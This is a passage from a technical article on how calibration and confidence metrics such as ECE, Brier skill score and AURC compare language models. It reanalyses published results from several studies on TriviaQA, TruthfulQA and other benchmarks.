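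Layers are harder to compare on TruthfulQA because it has only 817 questions. If 600 of them went to training, calibration and validation, acc@50 would be computed from about 108 answers. Its standard error could then be as high as 0.05, so only large differences between layers would be detectable.

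## How the metrics compare different models

When two confidence methods score the same answers, base accuracy is the same for both, so any difference in a metric comes from the confidences. When the model changes, the answers, base accuracy and confidences all change together. Suppose a second model answers the questions from the ten-answer example, gets eight right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90:

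| | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| acc@50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Brier skill score | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Excess AURC | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Excess AURC relative to random confidence | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The second model ties on acc@50 and has the better ECE and Brier score, although its confidences can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.04 lower, and Murphy's decomposition splits this difference into two parts. The uncertainty term, which depends only on base accuracy, falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The confidences make the score worse by 0.05.

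The second model may still be the better choice for someone who reads every answer and ignores the confidences, because it gives eight right answers instead of five. The original model is better for someone who has to decide which answers to check.

### Making the comparison fair

An evaluator should use the same questions, prompt and method of obtaining confidence for every model. Every model also has to answer every question, or the models will differ in coverage. The same grader should label all the answers, and it should preferably not be one of the models being compared.

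The next step is to report base accuracy, the Brier skill score and excess AURC (preferably relative to random confidence) alongside the raw metrics.

These corrections have their own bias. Suppose the original model learns the answers to questions 9 and 10 and now gives both with a confidence of 0.90, while everything else stays the same. The model is clearly better, and its ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.06. But its skill score falls from 0.16 to 0.08 and its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76, because the two errors that disappeared were the easiest to detect and the remaining ones are harder to tell from right answers. A lower skill score in a more accurate model therefore doesn't mean that its confidences have become worse, so the score should be reported with base accuracy.

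Another way to remove the effect of accuracy is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, as Luo and colleagues did for their three rewards. Both models then have the same correctness labels. But this leaves out every question that only one model got right, and those questions may matter most in choosing between the models.

The last step is to check whether a difference exceeds sampling error. A *paired* bootstrap gives an interval for the difference by drawing the same questions for both models each time and recording how far apart their scores are. If the metric uses base accuracy, the evaluator should recompute that in each draw too. The pairing matters because models tend to find the same questions hard. If the squared errors of each model have a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across questions, the difference in Brier score has a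 standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{N}}.$$

In the ten-answer example, $s$ is about 0.22. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.010 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 0.007 if their correlation is 0.5.

Comparing models by ECE takes extra care because chance tends to raise ECE more for a model whose confidences fill more bins. Simulating each model's ECE under perfect calibration shows how much of the difference between models comes from this effect.

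When many models are compared, some confidence intervals for the difference between two models will exclude zero by chance. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so about three pairs would appear to differ at the 95 percent level even if all twelve models were equally good.

### Five chat models in 2023

In five chat models, Tian and colleagues compared the *stated* confidence in a single guess with *sampled* confidence, the share of the most common answer among ten. These are the TriviaQA results, with Brier scores after temperature scaling and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, for which higher is better:

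| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, sampled | Brier, stated | Brier, sampled | Area, stated | Area, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.879 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.937 | 0.950 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.903 | 0.882 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.793 | 0.865 |

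Stated confidence has a lower ECE than sampled confidence for all five models, which supports the paper's main claim that these models can state better calibrated confidences than their sampled answers imply. But sampled confidence has the better Brier score for four models and the better area for three. Its advantage on both metrics is large for Claude 1.

More accurate answers may be part of the reason, along with better ranking. The most common of ten answers can differ from the single answer given with a stated confidence, and is often more accurate. The two methods can therefore differ in their answers as well as their confidences, much as two models would.

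Tian and colleagues don't report base accuracy, but the area under the accuracy-coverage curve limits its possible range. If confidence ranks answers at least as well as chance, the area is at least the base accuracy $a$ and at most about $a(1-\ln a)$, which a perfect ranking would give. For Claude 1, base accuracy could therefore be between 0.49 and 0.84 with stated confidence and between 0.62 and 0.92 with sampled confidence. These ranges overlap so much that the gap in area could come from better ranking, more right answers or both.

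Missing accuracy figures also affect comparisons between models. GPT-4's stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.084, much better than ChatGPT's 0.138. GPT-4's skill score would be 0.34 if it was right 85 percent of the time, but only 0.07 if it was right 90 percent of the time.

On TruthfulQA, every model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.345 and 0.440, compared with 0.024 to 0.072 on TriviaQA. The choice of benchmark therefore affected ECE far more than the choice of model. When GPT-4 had to choose from phrases such as "almost certain", it chose much less confident ones on TruthfulQA than on the other question sets. Its confidence seems to have fallen because the questions were harder for it, but not by the right amount.

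The grader may also have contributed. GPT-4 labelled the TriviaQA answers, including its own, because GPT-3.5 had often disagreed with a human on that dataset. GPT-3.5 labelled the TruthfulQA answers by comparing them with a reference answer. A truthful answer that made a different point from the reference could be marked wrong, which would make a confident model look more overconfident than it was.

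Changing the prompt could affect ECE more than changing the model. When ChatGPT gave four guesses with a probability for each, and its most probable guess counted as the answer, its ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.389 to 0.203. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.350 with one guess to 0.198 with four. ChatGPT's area also fell, from 0.545 to 0.455, so it became better calibrated but worse for filtering.

### Was GPT2-XL really better calibrated?

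Liu and colleagues used the geometric mean of token probabilities to compare eight open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They concluded that the smallest, GPT2-XL, was better calibrated than the larger and more accurate ones. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | TriviaQA acc@50 | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier | TruthfulQA acc@50 | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
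| GPT2-XL | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.186 | 0.041 | 0.118 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.564 | 0.133 | 0.213 | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.462 | 0.052 | 0.174 | 0.433 | 0.110 | 0.235 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.464 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.552 | 0.200 | 0.303 |

GPT2-XL's Brier score on TriviaQA is less than half of LLaMA-30B's. Based on its acc@50, only 50 of GPT2-XL's 500 most confident answers were right. If the other 500 were no more accurate, its base accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.10, and giving every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy would have produced a Brier score between 0.048 and 0.090. Under the same assumption, LLaMA-30B's base accuracy was between 0.23 and 0.46, and its constant-confidence score would have been between 0.178 and 0.249.

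The two constants therefore differ by at least 0.088, which is most of the 0.105 difference between the models' actual scores. Low base accuracy could explain all of that difference. GPT2-XL's skill score could be between −0.45 and 0.23, and LLaMA-30B's is between 0.02 and 0.30, so the data can't show that GPT2-XL's confidences were more informative.

GPT2-XL's ECE is not impressive either. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0 would have an ECE and a Brier score equal to its base accuracy. For GPT2-XL that would be 0.05 to 0.10, and its actual values, 0.063 and 0.069, are within that range. Liu and colleagues write that GPT2-XL's ECE and Brier score were consistently lower, but LLaMA-30B has a slightly lower ECE on TriviaQA.

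GPT2-XL was rarely overconfident when it was wrong, so it probably hallucinated less than the larger models under the confidence-based definition. But it also gave very few right answers. Even among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, nine out of ten were wrong.

Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, shows the opposite pattern. On TruthfulQA it has the highest acc@50 of all eight models, so its confidences were useful for filtering, but it has the worst ECE and Brier score. Liu and colleagues report that its accuracy exceeded 40 percent at a coverage of up to 99.8 percent, or 419 of the 420 questions, so exactly 168 answers must have been right, a base accuracy of 0.40. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.40 would produce a Brier score of 0.24. Vicuna's score of 0.303 is worse than that, which gives it a skill score of −0.26.

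Liu and colleagues see Vicuna's results as evidence that fine-tuning can harm calibration. Tian and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's token probabilities were also generally less well calibrated after training on human feedback than before.

They also conclude that larger models in the same family are better calibrated on short answers. On TriviaQA, ECE and the Brier score improved from LLaMA-13B to LLaMA-30B, but acc@50 fell by 0.102, more than three standard errors. The 30-billion-parameter model also ran at reduced numerical precision to fit on one graphics processor, so size was not the only difference between the models.

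At least one of the values reported for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA must be wrong. Its acc@50 of 0.012 would mean two or three right answers among the top 210, but its coverage at 40 percent accuracy implies at least 20 right answers among the top 49 of those. Checking metrics against one another is easy and can catch errors before they affect a comparison.

### The best confidence method depends on the model

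More recent studies compare confidence methods across several model families. Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy and a correctness probe on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probe reads the activations for the prompt, before the model has written its answer. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
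| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy detects errors better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, the probe does better for Qwen, and the two tie for Gemma. Among the models, Llama's errors are the easiest to detect with semantic entropy, but Qwen's are the easiest with the probe, so a claim that one model "knows when it is wrong" better than another needs to specify the method.

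The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 to 0.54, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. Phillips and colleagues combined the scores with logistic regression, and this generally improved AUROC and excess AURC, averaged over the four models. They fitted the combination on the same answers as the probe, which they say makes its results slightly overoptimistic.

They also propose *target calibration error* (TCE) to measure whether a system keeps to an error limit. For each target error rate from 5 to 30 percent, they choose a threshold on separate data and measure the error rate among accepted test answers. TCE is the average absolute gap between the target and actual error rates.

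TCE works for comparing confidence scores on one model, but not for comparing models with different accuracies. Suppose a model is wrong 10 percent of the time. With a target error rate of 30 percent, the system accepts every answer and has an error rate of 10 percent. This adds a gap of 0.20 to the TCE calculation, even though the system did better than required. Averaged over all the targets, the model would have a TCE of about 0.08 even if it met every stricter target exactly, while a model that is wrong 30 percent of the time could have a TCE of zero. Counting only the amount by which the error rate exceeds the target would avoid this problem.

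### Eight models with one confidence method

Xu and colleagues applied TRACE+, their method based on token-level uncertainty, to eight models. They fitted it separately for each model, using graded answers from the same task:

| Model | TriviaQA Brier | TriviaQA AUROC | TruthfulQA Brier | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.108 | 0.853 | 0.100 | 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.132 | 0.878 | 0.089 | 0.768 |
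| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.158 | 0.801 | 0.085 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.160 | 0.847 | 0.091 | 0.654 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.165 | 0.823 | 0.096 | 0.739 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.174 | 0.784 | 0.084 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2-57B | 0.180 | 0.780 | 0.096 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.728 | 0.099 | 0.773 |

AUROC and Brier score rank the models in nearly the same order on TriviaQA, but in something closer to reverse order on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the three models with the highest AUROC are among the four with the worst Brier scores, and Llama-3.1-8B has the second-best Brier score but the second-worst AUROC.

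Differences in base accuracy are the likely reason. Only 10.5 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA answers counted as correct, and the other models probably had similar accuracy, given their low Brier scores. At these levels, getting more answers right raises the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy, from 0.090 at an accuracy of 0.10 to 0.113 at 0.13. This increase is larger than the range of Brier scores in the TruthfulQA column, so a model could fall to last place by answering a few more questions correctly.

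Averaging over tasks can hide the same problem. Xu and colleagues also tested seven of the models on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and averaged the results over all three tasks. Qwen3-32B has the third-best average Brier score of the seven (0.108) but the lowest average accuracy (0.242).

Qwen3-32B's Brier score on SVAMP is 0.017, which implies that nearly all its answers there had the same label. If nearly all had been right, its average accuracy would have been above 0.3, so it must have got almost every problem wrong. That is implausible for a model of its size and suggests a problem with the format of its answers or with the grading. Without SVAMP, its average Brier score is 0.153, the worst of the seven models.

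Comparisons within each model are more reliable, because all the confidence methods score the same answers. TRACE+ had a better Brier score than the best of the other methods in all 21 combinations of the seven models and three tasks, and a better AUROC in 17. Xu and colleagues chose the best other method after seeing the results, which favours the other methods. But TRACE+ combines several features using graded answers, while the AUROC of each other method comes from a single score without such fitting.

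On TriviaQA, TRACE+ improved AUROC by at most 0.025 over the best other method, and for two models it scored 0.001 lower. The best other method varied by model, as it did in the comparison of semantic entropy and the probe. It was the first token's probability for three models, the highest entropy at any token for two, the product of token probabilities for two, and the highest entropy over a short stretch of tokens for one.

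### Accuracy and prompts also change ECE

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence methods on 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using four prompt styles and four question sets. The sets included TriviaQA but not TruthfulQA.

Their own method, Calib, trains a separate language model with only 110 million parameters to predict whether an answer is correct, using the text of the question and the answer. One version also takes other large models' answers as input, so it can use disagreement among them as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Calib had the lowest error more often than the established methods did, but no method was best in every comparison. Counting wins gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1.

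The relationship between ECE and accuracy is more useful for comparing models. For sequence likelihood and stated confidence, ECE fell as accuracy rose, as it would if a model's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions. If a model always gives a confidence of 0.95, its ECE is 0.55 at an accuracy of 0.40 and 0.15 at an accuracy of 0.80. A more accurate model can therefore have a much lower ECE than its predecessor without being any better at assessing its own answers. Calib's ECE stayed fairly stable across accuracies, presumably because Calib learned from graded answers how often each model was right.

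The best method also depended on the model's accuracy. Versions of Calib had the lowest ECE when a model answered less than 70 percent of the questions correctly. Above that level, Platt scaling of the model's own sequence likelihood did best. A method that helped weak models on TriviaQA may therefore be a poor choice for current models, which answer most of the questions correctly.

Xia and colleagues report large effects of the prompt as well. These are the results for the sequence likelihoods of two models on Natural Questions, with the area under the accuracy-coverage curve:

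| Prompt | Gemma 2 27B ECE | Gemma 2 27B area | Llama 3.1 70B ECE | Llama 3.1 70B area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.704 | 0.301 | 0.704 |
| Answer only | 0.447 | 0.713 | 0.308 | 0.722 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.395 | 0.671 | 0.274 | 0.619 |
| Six examples, then answer | 0.235 | 0.584 | 0.172 | 0.640 |

Llama has a lower ECE than Gemma when both use the same prompt. But Gemma with six examples has a lower ECE than Llama with any of the other three prompts, so an evaluator who compared values from papers that used different prompts could wrongly conclude that Gemma is better calibrated. The six examples also lowered the area for both models compared with asking for the answer alone. They generally raised accuracy, which by itself would increase the area, so the ranking must have become considerably worse.

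### What developers report

These studies cover open models and a few chat models from 2023, but not the frontier models of 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the developers' documents they checked.

What is available for some newer models is a count of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, such as the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues used to compare o4-mini with GPT-5-mini. This gives one coverage and one error rate per model. It can still support a comparison if the reader decides how many right answers one wrong answer should cancel. If model 1 has $c_1$ right and $w_1$ wrong answers, model 2 has $c_2$ and $w_2$, and model 1 has more of both, model 2 is the better choice when that penalty is above

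$$\frac{c_1 - c_2}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

o4-mini gives slightly more right answers than GPT-5-mini but many more wrong ones, so even a small penalty for wrong answers favours GPT-5-mini. These counts don't show how either model would perform at a different coverage. An outside evaluator would have to collect stated confidences or repeated samples to measure that for a model that returns only text.
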